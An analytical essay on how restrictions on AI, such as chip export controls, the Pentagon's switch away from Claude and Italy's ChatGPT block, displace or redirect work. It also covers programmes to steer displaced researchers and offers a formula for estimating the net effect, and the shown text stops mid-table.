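In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese developers could still train any model they liked, so the controls displaced few people, but they changed where developers got their computing and how much of it they needed.

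Developers turned first to chips that the rules still allowed. Nvidia designed weaker versions for the Chinese market. DeepSeek, which grew out of the High-Flyer hedge fund, used one of them, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Tencent built its Hunyuan-Large model with another permitted chip, the H20. Gupta, Walker and Reddie attribute this to software and modelling techniques that got more out of less capable hardware (*Whack-a-Chip*, 2024).

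The American government later required licences for the H20 as well, which left Nvidia with unsold stock and a charge of several billion dollars. In January 2026 it loosened the policy for some chips, including Nvidia's more powerful H200. Officials now consider those applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. These changes make it hard to assess the effect of the controls as if they were one policy.

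Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries and send training jobs to them over the internet. The controls applied to sales of hardware, so renting from a foreign owner was legal. A US agency began mapping the practice after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, as Stanciuc reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). Only the computing moves abroad, so renting costs far less than relocating a laboratory or a bitcoin mine.

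Guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that companies with headquarters in China need a licence even when they buy chips through a foreign subsidiary (CM Trade Law, 2026). In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused it of distillation, which here meant training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026), and Kratsios said only that the chips were "likely" for training.

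In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It mainly wanted capacity for running its models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Later that month the Commerce Department moved to stop companies from bypassing the hardware controls by renting remote access to chips in data centres around the world (Haslam, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, 2026). The new rule is only a few weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how much computing Chinese developers will lose or how much of it they can replace.

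Chinese-made chips are another alternative, and Huawei's sales of them are growing quickly from a low base. A polemical newsletter article, The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and expected revenue at $12 billion in 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts Nvidia's lost sales at $8 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, Nvidia's lost sales would equal Huawei's expected 2026 revenue in about four and a half months. Revenue is a poor measure of computing power, since prices differ, but the figures suggest that Huawei has replaced only part of what Nvidia would have sold.

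### Did the controls slow China or make it more efficient?

Critics of the controls cite this adaptation as evidence of failure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* lists stockpiled chips, cloud rentals and faster domestic innovation among the Chinese responses, and the policy institute CEPA concludes that American pressure appears to be speeding up Chinese innovation. A defender of the controls quoted by The Cipher Brief accepts that smuggling happens but says the rules still impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI development. The same article says the controls accelerated a push for chip self-sufficiency that China had begun decades earlier.

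These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can become more efficient and still fall behind where it would have been. If the controls halve a company's supply of chips, and its engineers find a method that needs a third less computing for the same result, the company can do 75% of the work it could have done with all its chips and the old method. But if the engineers would have found the method anyway, the company can do only half the work it could have done without the controls. American developers also want cheaper training, so at least some of these methods would probably have appeared without the controls.

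Jin and colleagues provide evidence that the controls redirected research. They followed public GitHub projects involving language models and counted "forks", the copies programmers make to change or build on a project. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among projects associated with China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The gap was widest around the export controls on advanced chips.

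Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on computing efficiency after October 2022, including compressing models, adapting them with less computing and running them on small devices. This redirection within AI has a great deal of spillback, since methods that save computing also make large models cheaper to develop.

Jin and colleagues describe these patterns as consistent with a response to the controls, and the data support little more than that. The Chinese government had already been encouraging open and collaborative innovation since 2015, and a popular model released in the same weeks as a new rule would also produce a jump in forks. Copying a project takes a few seconds, so the number of forks is weak evidence of how many researchers changed subject. The shift in topics is better evidence, although companies competing to offer cheap models would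 have had a reason to study efficiency even without the controls.

Studies of company spending give less support to the idea that restrictions spur innovation. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched Chinese companies on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, with similar unlisted companies from 2015 to 2022. Listing did not raise companies' research spending or research intensity. CEPA cites a study in which controls on technology with military uses, from 2007 to 2019, led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. The two results are compatible because companies could produce such innovations by changing what they researched without spending more.

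Both studies cover mostly the years before the chip controls, and neither focuses on AI developers. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa note in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026) that there is little evidence on what happens to the targeted companies' finances. No study has measured how capable Chinese models would have been with unrestricted chips. Moonshot's search for foreign capacity still suggests that the restrictions were hindering it, since a company with enough chips at home would have little reason to look in Europe.

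American suppliers lost business whether or not the export controls slowed China. A 2024 report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that affected American companies ended relationships with targeted Chinese customers and did not form new ones elsewhere. Their revenue, profits, bank credit and employment fell after the October 2022 controls were announced, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*.

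### Face recognition for the police

In June 2020, during protests over police violence against Black Americans, three technology companies announced limits on face recognition within four days. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon said it would bar police from using its product for a year, and Microsoft announced its own limit a day later, according to EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it, according to Vanian's *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (2020).

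The announcements stopped little work. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use* reports that Smith also said Microsoft had not been selling face recognition to police. IBM's business in the technology was already minimal, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*, and the company still seemed to be supplying police with crime-prediction software. Amazon and Microsoft could keep selling face recognition to other customers.

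The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that most police forces bought from smaller specialists. Clearview AI, which matches photographs against pictures collected from the internet, had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada, and the Japanese company NEC licensed its system to 20 forces. The specialists had not promised to withdraw, so a police force that wanted the technology could keep its supplier or sign up with one of them. The larger companies' withdrawal left the specialists with fewer competitors.

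Nobody seems to have counted police searches before and after June 2020, so the moratoria may have had a small effect on police use. Some forces may have stopped using the technology because the protests had made it controversial. That would be an effect of public opinion, which also prompted the companies' moratoria, so the two effects would be hard to separate even with good data.

IBM went further than the other two companies because it also ended research and development on facial recognition, according to Computer Weekly. It also had one of the smaller businesses to lose. Its researchers could have moved to other image recognition work, where most of their methods would still apply, or joined a company that sold to police. There is no public record of which they did.

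### Project Maven after Google

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google was one of its contractors. When Google's employees found out, thousands signed a petition and several resigned. In 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract and published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. The contract was worth about $9 million, but Google had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018).

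Maven continued after Google's contract ended in 2019. Google's algorithms had supported operations in Afghanistan until then, and the Maven team kept using them while another company maintained them. That arrangement ended in early 2020, when Apple bought the second company and stopped its Maven work, as Kraus recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Staff who refuse to continue a project can withhold future work but usually can't take back what they have already delivered.

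Microsoft and Amazon took over part of the work, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. Palantir, a data analysis company whose Pentagon business had seemed to be fading, gained the most. It built the platform on which soldiers now see Maven's results and received a $91.2 million contract that began in September 2020, according to Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. By 2022, American forces were using the system to pass possible targets to Ukraine, as many as 267 in one day. NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

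Google's departure may have delayed Maven. A member of the team claimed in a LinkedIn post that resistance at Google had held up the use of AI on drone video, and he blamed the delay for an American strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the 2021 withdrawal. His claim is impossible to test, and he had spent years defending the project. Maven also had problems unrelated to Google. Special forces in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Even after operators had learned to get some use from the software, more than half of its detections were wrong. Weak technology probably held Maven back more than losing Google did.

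Google's own withdrawal lasted about eight years. In February 2025 the company removed its promise about weapons, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that about 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal before Google agreed to it, and that the number later reached about a thousand. She quotes a former Google engineer who thinks layoffs and tighter control of internal communication have weakened employees' influence.

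### The Pentagon without Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with similar concerns, but this time the customer ended the relationship. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for all lawful purposes, and in late February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, and some contractors immediately cut ties, according to Fortune (2026). Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*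 (2026).

Replacement suppliers appeared as soon as Anthropic was blacklisted. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours, according to Scientific American. xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. By April, generals and investors were also calling small defence AI companies, Stone reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). At the end of August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

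The Pentagon signed a new supplier within hours, but replacing Anthropic's software took months. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products that the military was using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved, including everything in Maven, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of a BBC report, that the department had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of so many systems. The BBC reported on 5 October that the military had stopped using Claude.

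The switch therefore took about seven months. It used engineers' time, but the military never had to work without a model, because Claude stayed in place until its replacement was ready. An immediate ban would have been far more disruptive.

Michael said the change had "been great" and told reporters that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael had led the failed negotiations, so he had a strong motive to praise the change, and the Pentagon has published no tests to confirm his claims. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government portal, which doesn't let users build agents or connect AI to their inboxes,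 so the remark would apply to any model on that portal.

Anthropic lost its military business, while the activity it objected to continued with other companies' models. The dispute had some effect on those companies' terms. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's conditions, then added limits on surveillance after public and staff protests. Google's agreement says its models "should not be used" for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that it does not oblige the Pentagon to comply. The Pentagon could easily replace Anthropic because suppliers were competing, though the publicity made it harder for the replacements to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offered.

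### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its model. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The block came without warning and affected only one country, which makes it unusually easy to study.

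Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected the hourly GitHub activity of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Using difference-in-differences, they found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT and then recovered. On the working days before the block, programmers in Italy and the other countries had followed very similar hourly patterns. The block had almost no effect on activities where ChatGPT would be no help, such as adding a member to a project. Searches for tools that get around internet censorship rose sharply in Italy, which suggests that many users bypassed the block to keep using ChatGPT.

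Their follow-up paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), complicates that result. Using daily data and a larger sample of over 36,000 users, they found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Novices may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes before the block. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available during the block, so programmers had a legal substitute that some already used.

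*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, and explains that such figures may be too low because the calculation treats every Italian user as blocked, including those who got around the block. If a quarter of Italian users got around it and lost no productivity, the average fall among the rest would have been 11.6%.

These estimates range from a 50% drop in output to a gain for some users, partly because the studies measure different kinds of output. The 50% figure covers only two working days and seems to reflect people rearranging their work. Together, the estimates suggest that the disruption was brief and, for most programmers, small. They also concern people who use AI, and the block did not stop anyone from developing it. OpenAI's researchers were not in Italy, and the company lost access to one market for a month.

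### Nineteen days without two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed a stricter restriction, ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could find.

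*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice. The restriction stopped more activity than the government had ordered. The same thing happened when Cruise suspended its whole fleet after losing its permits in one state, but this time the company had no practical way to comply exactly. To measure the gross effect of such a rule, a government has to include the people it never meant to restrict.

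The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 at the end of June and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

There are no public figures on where the users went in the meantime. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the easiest response was to choose an older Claude model from the same menu. Customers who needed the strongest model could have gone to OpenAI or Google, and some may have postponed work. Companies that pass requests to several developers' models could measure this from their own records, which show when a customer switches models. Without such data, it is unclear whether Anthropic lost customers or only their use of two products.

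### Which cases lost time and which only changed supplier

The table compares the cases by what people and organisations lost, apart from what the supplier lost.

| Case | What replaced it | Evidence of loss to the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China, since 2022 | Permitted chips, rented chips abroad, Huawei chips, more efficient methods | Moonshot's search for chips in Europe suggests a shortage, size not measured |
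| Police face recognition, 2020 | Specialists such as Clearview AI | None measured |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google's existing algorithms, then Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon | A possible delay, not measured |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | OpenAI, xAI and Google | About seven months of switching, with Claude running meanwhile |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Censorship-avoiding tools, GitHub Copilot | A few days of lower output for some programmers |
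| Two Claude models, June 2026 | Probably older Claude models and rivals | 19 days, effect not measured |

The number of alternative suppliers explains most of the pattern. Several companies could analyse drone video or provide a chatbot, so losing one of them did little more than delay the customer. Far fewer companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and the American rules covered all the leading American designs. Of the cases here, only the chip controls forced the affected companies to change how they develop AI.

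Time limits also matter, as they did in biology. Phasing out Claude did the Pentagon little harm because six months' notice was almost enough time to replace it. The restrictions in Italy and in June 2026 came without notice, and in Italy most of the measured fall in output came in the first days.

All the supplier cases restricted one organisation and left its rivals free, so they are weak evidence about a rule that applies to every developer. If the US government had forbidden military use of all language models, the Pentagon couldn't have turned to OpenAI. The chip controls come closer to such a rule within China. Developers there have had to keep adapting for four years, though they could get around the controls by renting chips abroad or buying permitted ones.

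Information is scarcest on individual researchers. Several Google employees resigned over Maven, and at least one senior employee left OpenAI after its Pentagon deal. Reporters know of these people because they spoke publicly, and there is no count of colleagues who quietly moved to another team. GitHub forks show which projects programmers copied, and research topics show what a country's papers are about, but neither shows whether individual researchers changed subjects.

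The June 2026 order is the only case that directly barred AI researchers from using particular models, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample suggests that many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries, so a longer order could have displaced a large part of a laboratory's staff. Those people could have worked on older models, moved to an employer whose models the order didn't name, or left the country. Nineteen days was probably too short for many of Anthropic's foreign employees to make that choice, and the company hasn't published what they did during that time.

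## Can displaced researchers be steered towards safer work?

Governments that close a line of work seldom try to choose where its researchers go next. The largest attempt followed the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, when Western governments and donors paid tens of thousands of scientists to stay in civilian research. No rule had stopped the scientists' work, but Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that unpaid weapons experts would sell their knowledge abroad.

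### Five hundred dollars to stay in science

In December 1992 the financier George Soros pledged $100 million for former Soviet scientists. His foundation's first programme gave $500 in cash, about a year's salary at the time, to any basic scientist who applied and had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Applicants had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 continuing a research project they named.

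*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) used the three-paper rule to estimate the grants' effects. Suppose two physicists had each published two papers between 1989 and 1993. One had published another in 1988 and qualified, while the other's earlier paper came out in 1987 and didn't count. The two are probably very similar otherwise, so a later difference between many such pairs is good evidence of the grants' effect. Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and kept more of them in science.

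An earlier draft, Ganguli (2011), reports that recipients published about 4.8 extra papers between 1994 and 2002, compared with 3.5 for scientists just below the cutoff, at roughly $100 per extra paper. The share still publishing in 1998–2002 rose by 40 percentage points, from 50%.

Those effects are less certain than they look. Many eligible scientists never applied, so qualifying raised the chance of getting a grant by only about 15 percentage points. As a result, scientists who qualified were only about six points more likely to stay in science than those who didn't. The method multiplies that gap by nearly seven to estimate the effect per recipient, which multiplies any error too. Ganguli also counted people as staying in science if they published at least one paper, so a physicist who took up secret military work would count as having left.

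The grants kept scientists outside Moscow in science, but not those in Moscow, who had more job options and other possible funders. An AI engineer with several job offers is more like the Moscow scientists, so a modest grant would probably have little effect. The $500 grant did reduce emigration among Moscow scientists who kept publishing. A second grant of $1,000 for the top applicants' research teams seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept their work good enough to attract foreign employers.

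Soros's money mostly kept scientists from leaving. It paid them to continue work they had already chosen, so the results don't show how much it would cost to move them to a different subject.

### Would they have worked for Iran or North Korea?

Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, and about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, 12% of those who had received Western grants would consider it, compared with 25% of those who had not. Having done weapons research made no difference to whether scientists would consider it.

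Scientists had to compete for Western grants, so recipients may already have been more successful or better connected in the West. Comparing winners with rejected applicants would have reduced this problem, but only about 70 people in the survey had applied and failed. Russian grants didn't reduce willingness to work in these countries, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a 2005 conference paper on the same survey. Perhaps foreign contacts mattered as well as money, or perhaps the Russian grants, which tended to be small, weren't worth enough.

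The survey also missed many of the scientists who worried governments most. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, and Gerber and Ball (2008) note in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* that the sample left out scientists in the military-industrial complex. The US State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own grant programme. Saying one would consider a job is also weak evidence that one would take it, as the surveys of stem cell scientists showed.

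### Paying weapons scientists for civilian work

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) paid for civilian projects that weapons scientists proposed and its member governments approved. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to create it in 1992, and it opened in Moscow in 1994. By 2012 it had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with some 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). That comes to about $11,600 per participant over 18 years. By the end of 2017, the total value of its projects had passed $1.2 billion, according to the ISTC.

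Critics said that the money also preserved weapons expertise. American government auditors warned in 1995 that projects didn't always pay for all of a scientist's time and that most participants still worked at weapons institutes, the National Academies recounted in 1996. The scientists could have spent the rest of their time on weapons. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, said that by supporting those institutes the centre had probably undone any good it did, according to an Associated Press story in Lincoln Daily News (2011).

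The best evidence for this criticism comes from a similar programme run by the US Department of Energy. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of its projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved didn't claim any weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the West.

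The political scientist Sharon Weiner attributes much of this to how the programmes measured success. In the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, she explains that they were supposed to create permanent civilian jobs, especially for older weapons experts whose skills the new economy didn't want. Short research contracts were easier to arrange, and Congress could see how many scientists had received one. The programmes reported tens of thousands of scientists "engaged" but created a few thousand jobs at most. The Energy Department claimed 2,790 jobs, one for every six scientists it had supported, but didn't check the figure.

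Some projects also wasted the scientists' skills. The Pentagon chose American business partners by lowest bid, and many of them made simple consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking the nuclear weapons experts at Los Alamos to make nappies.

The centre's director, Adriaan van der Meer, replied that it had created a civilian research community almost from nothing in a country where 85% of scientists had worked in military laboratories. Another expert in the Associated Press story argued that Russia's weapons institutes were less of a threat to the United States than weapons programmes in Iran or North Korea. The National Academies pointed out that the centre couldn't stop a determined spy, though it could give ordinary scientists less reason to sell what they knew. After the auditors' report, the Energy Department reviewed its own programme and concluded that the programme still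 served American interests, but it cancelled two projects and began phasing out more than 50 others.

Both sides could be right, depending on where the scientists would otherwise have gone. Paying them to stay at a Russian weapons institute reduced the danger if they would have gone to Iran. If they would have become shopkeepers, the payments preserved skills that would have faded.

AI has a similar trade-off. Paying researchers to stay close to their old subject lets them resume quickly when a temporary restriction ends, but if the restriction is meant to be permanent, it keeps a trained workforce ready for anyone who breaks the rule.

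The civilian work most similar to researchers' former weapons work can also be the most dangerous. One ISTC-supported project, completed in 2011, studied the genetic material of smallpox strains at Vector, a former Soviet bioweapons institute in Siberia. Another at the same institute monitored flu in birds and pigs.

### Slowing one line while speeding another

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out a broader version of this idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They argue that governments and funders should consider the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. A technology can reduce risk by making a dangerous one safer, defending against it, or serving as a less dangerous substitute. For AI, that could mean detecting when a model is deceiving its users, fixing software flaws before AI-assisted hackers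 find them, or designing drugs with a specialised model instead of a general one.

A restriction by itself only delays a line of AI development, and some of the people it displaces may move to work that still advances that line, such as the Chinese research on efficiency that followed the American chip controls.

Suppose a ban displaces 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 600 move to cheaper training methods, 300 to products and 100 to safety. If half of the work on cheaper training still advances the restricted line, and none of the other work does, the spillback equals the work of 300 people and the restricted line's net loss is 700. If a funder persuades 200 of the 600 to work on safety instead, the spillback falls to 200, the net loss grows to 800, and the number of new safety researchers triples to 300.

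A restriction can also harm protective work. The 2025 American order on pathogens, for example, stopped studies of how tuberculosis survives drugs. Much AI safety research requires access to advanced models, so a rule that closed those models to everyone would harm it too.

Protective work may not be enough without a restriction either. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be much cheaper than the defence against them, and even a good defence can arrive too late. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument for banning some AI research outright in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

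### What a draft AI treaty would do about researchers

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban the largest training runs. It would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training them outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. It would allow and encourage specialised work such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Member countries would also have to stop funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise helping prohibited research elsewhere, which would make relocation among them difficult.

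Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, told them where the limits were, and punished violations. International inspectors could interview people who had done restricted work, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum.

The draft article on researchers provides for contact, monitoring and penalties, but doesn't require anyone to fund new jobs. Scher and colleagues discuss incentives in their commentary, citing the ISTC as a precedent for tracking researchers' employment and for paying people whom the treaty might put out of work. They also mention the German rocket engineers whom the United States hired after the Second World War, and a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists.

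The case for paying researchers may be stronger in AI than it was in Russia. A nuclear physicist can't do much without a laboratory, whereas Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers using ordinary computers could work on alternative approaches to AI. Inspectors would struggle to detect such a group. A well-paid job elsewhere would give these researchers less reason to start such work, and their employer would notice if they stopped turning up.

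### How many people could safer AI work take on?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. They started from the 2,708 contributors listed for six models and allowed for companies that don't publish such lists. The lists date from 2024 and 2025, so the number is probably higher now.

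The AI safety field is much smaller. By one estimate, about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research in 2025 and another 500 on related work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If a quarter of the 5,000 switched to technical safety, the field would grow from 600 people to 1,850. At its recent pace of doubling every three years, it would take almost five years to grow that much. The newcomers would know how to build models but would need experienced researchers to help them choose useful problems, and there would be only about one for every two newcomers.

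Pay at the leading companies varies widely, but if each post costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, the 1,250 new posts would cost $625 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major safety donor, gave about $29 million to AI projects in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in total in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's published grant total rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, though some of that may not be for AI. If Longview continues at that rate, the three will give about $480 million in 2026, and much of that will pay for people already in the field. Coefficient Giving, a larger funder, gave about $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, but it doesn't publish all its AI grants.

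Donors would therefore have to give far more to employ even a quarter of the displaced staff at that price. Hiring all 5,000 would cost $2.5 billion a year, about 1.5% of what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised in the first quarter of 2026. But investors provided that money in the hope of a return, which safety research rarely offers, so governments would probably have to pay. Salaries might fall if a restriction removed the employers who had bid them up.

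Steering displaced AI researchers towards safer work would be far more expensive than the programmes for former Soviet scientists. Soros could offer 28,000 people a year's salary for about $14 million because Russian wages had collapsed.

Computing power would probably be easier to provide. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so giving that many to each of the 1,250 researchers would take 20,000 chips, worth about $625 million. The largest data centres have more than 100,000 chips, and a ban on large training runs would leave many chips less heavily used. Their owners would still need a reason to lend them, since they could sell the capacity to businesses running existing models.

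Medicine and other sciences employ many more people than AI safety does, so they could probably take on more engineers than it could. However, a specialist in language models would need colleagues who know the new field, and funders might have to pay a lot to get researchers to move to a field far from their own, as they would with American biomedical scientists.

A cheaper programme could focus on the few hundred people most able to restart the restricted work. Funding 500 of them at $1 million each would cost $500 million a year. But those people would have the best offers from abroad, and funders would have to identify them correctly, which the Energy Department often failed to do in Russia.

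## How can the net effect of a narrow AI restriction be estimated?

Nobody has measured the net effect of a narrow restriction on AI development, but an analyst can estimate it by tracing where the displaced effort goes and adding up the part that still helps the restricted line.

Suppose 100 researchers, with their money and chips, work on one line of AI, and a rule stops 80 of them. The other 20 carry on as before. Twenty of the 80 resume the same work in another country, where they get 70% as much done, adding the equivalent of 14 researchers. Another 40 move to other AI work, where they are 80% as productive as before. Since 30% of that work still advances the restricted line, they add the equivalent of 9.6 researchers (40 × 0.8 × 0.3). The last 20 leave research. The restricted line ends up with the equivalent of 43.6 researchers (20 + 14 + 9.6), so the gross cut is 80% but the net cut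 is about 56%.

The same sum as a formula is:

E = (1 − c) + c × (a × p + b × q × k)

E is the effort left on the restricted line and c is the effort that the rule stops, both as shares of what effort on the line would have been without the rule. Of the stopped effort, a fraction a relocates, a fraction b goes to other work, and the rest exits. Relocated effort is p times as productive as before, and redirected effort is q times as productive. The spillback is k.

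### Three illustrative cases

The example above is the base case in the table. The values are illustrations, not estimates for any real rule. All three cases use c = 0.8, p = 0.7 and q = 0.8.

| Illustrative case | Relocated (a) | Redirected (b) | Spillback (k) | Effort left (E) | Net cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.436 | 56% |
| High spillback | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.596 | 40% |
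| Wider agreement | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.362 | 64% |

Spillback might be as high as 0.8 if a rule stopped work on large language models and most of the researchers moved to image models built in much the same way. In the third case, more countries adopt the rule, so fewer researchers can relocate, and those who would have relocated take up other AI work.

The wider agreement increases the net cut by about seven percentage points. If spillback were 0.8, the increase would be only one point, from 40% to 41%, because a redirected researcher would help the restricted line almost as much (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) as one who had moved abroad (0.7). Signing up more countries therefore achieves little if neighbouring work contributes heavily to the restricted line. A government would then gain more by extending the rule to that work.

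### How much slower is progress with less effort?

Progress falls by a smaller proportion than effort, so a field that loses half of its researchers loses less than half of its progress. Two teams working on the same problem may duplicate each other's work, and the second copy of an idea adds almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many people are available. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds that researchers in a larger field have to spend more of their time catching up with one another.

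Economists usually represent this with an exponent, λ, so that speed = E^λ. If λ is 0.5, speed varies with the square root of effort, and progress in the base case runs at √0.436, or 66% of normal speed. Two years under the restriction then yield about 1.3 years of normal progress, a loss of about 0.7 years. High spillback reduces the loss to about 0.5 years, and the wider agreement raises it to 0.8. If all the stopped effort vanished, the loss would be 1.1 years.

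Recent work relevant to AI research uses values of λ from 0.14 to 0.75, partly because they apply to different things. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6 when researchers and the computing for their experiments change together, and 0.3 when only the researchers do. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses about 0.4 for human labour, based on data on the chess program Stockfish. It reduces this to 0.14 for money because labour grows only about a third as much as spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 0.75 from work by economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on research across the whole economy. The table applies each value to the base case.

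| What falls to 43.6% of normal | Exponent (λ) | Speed of progress | Time lost in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
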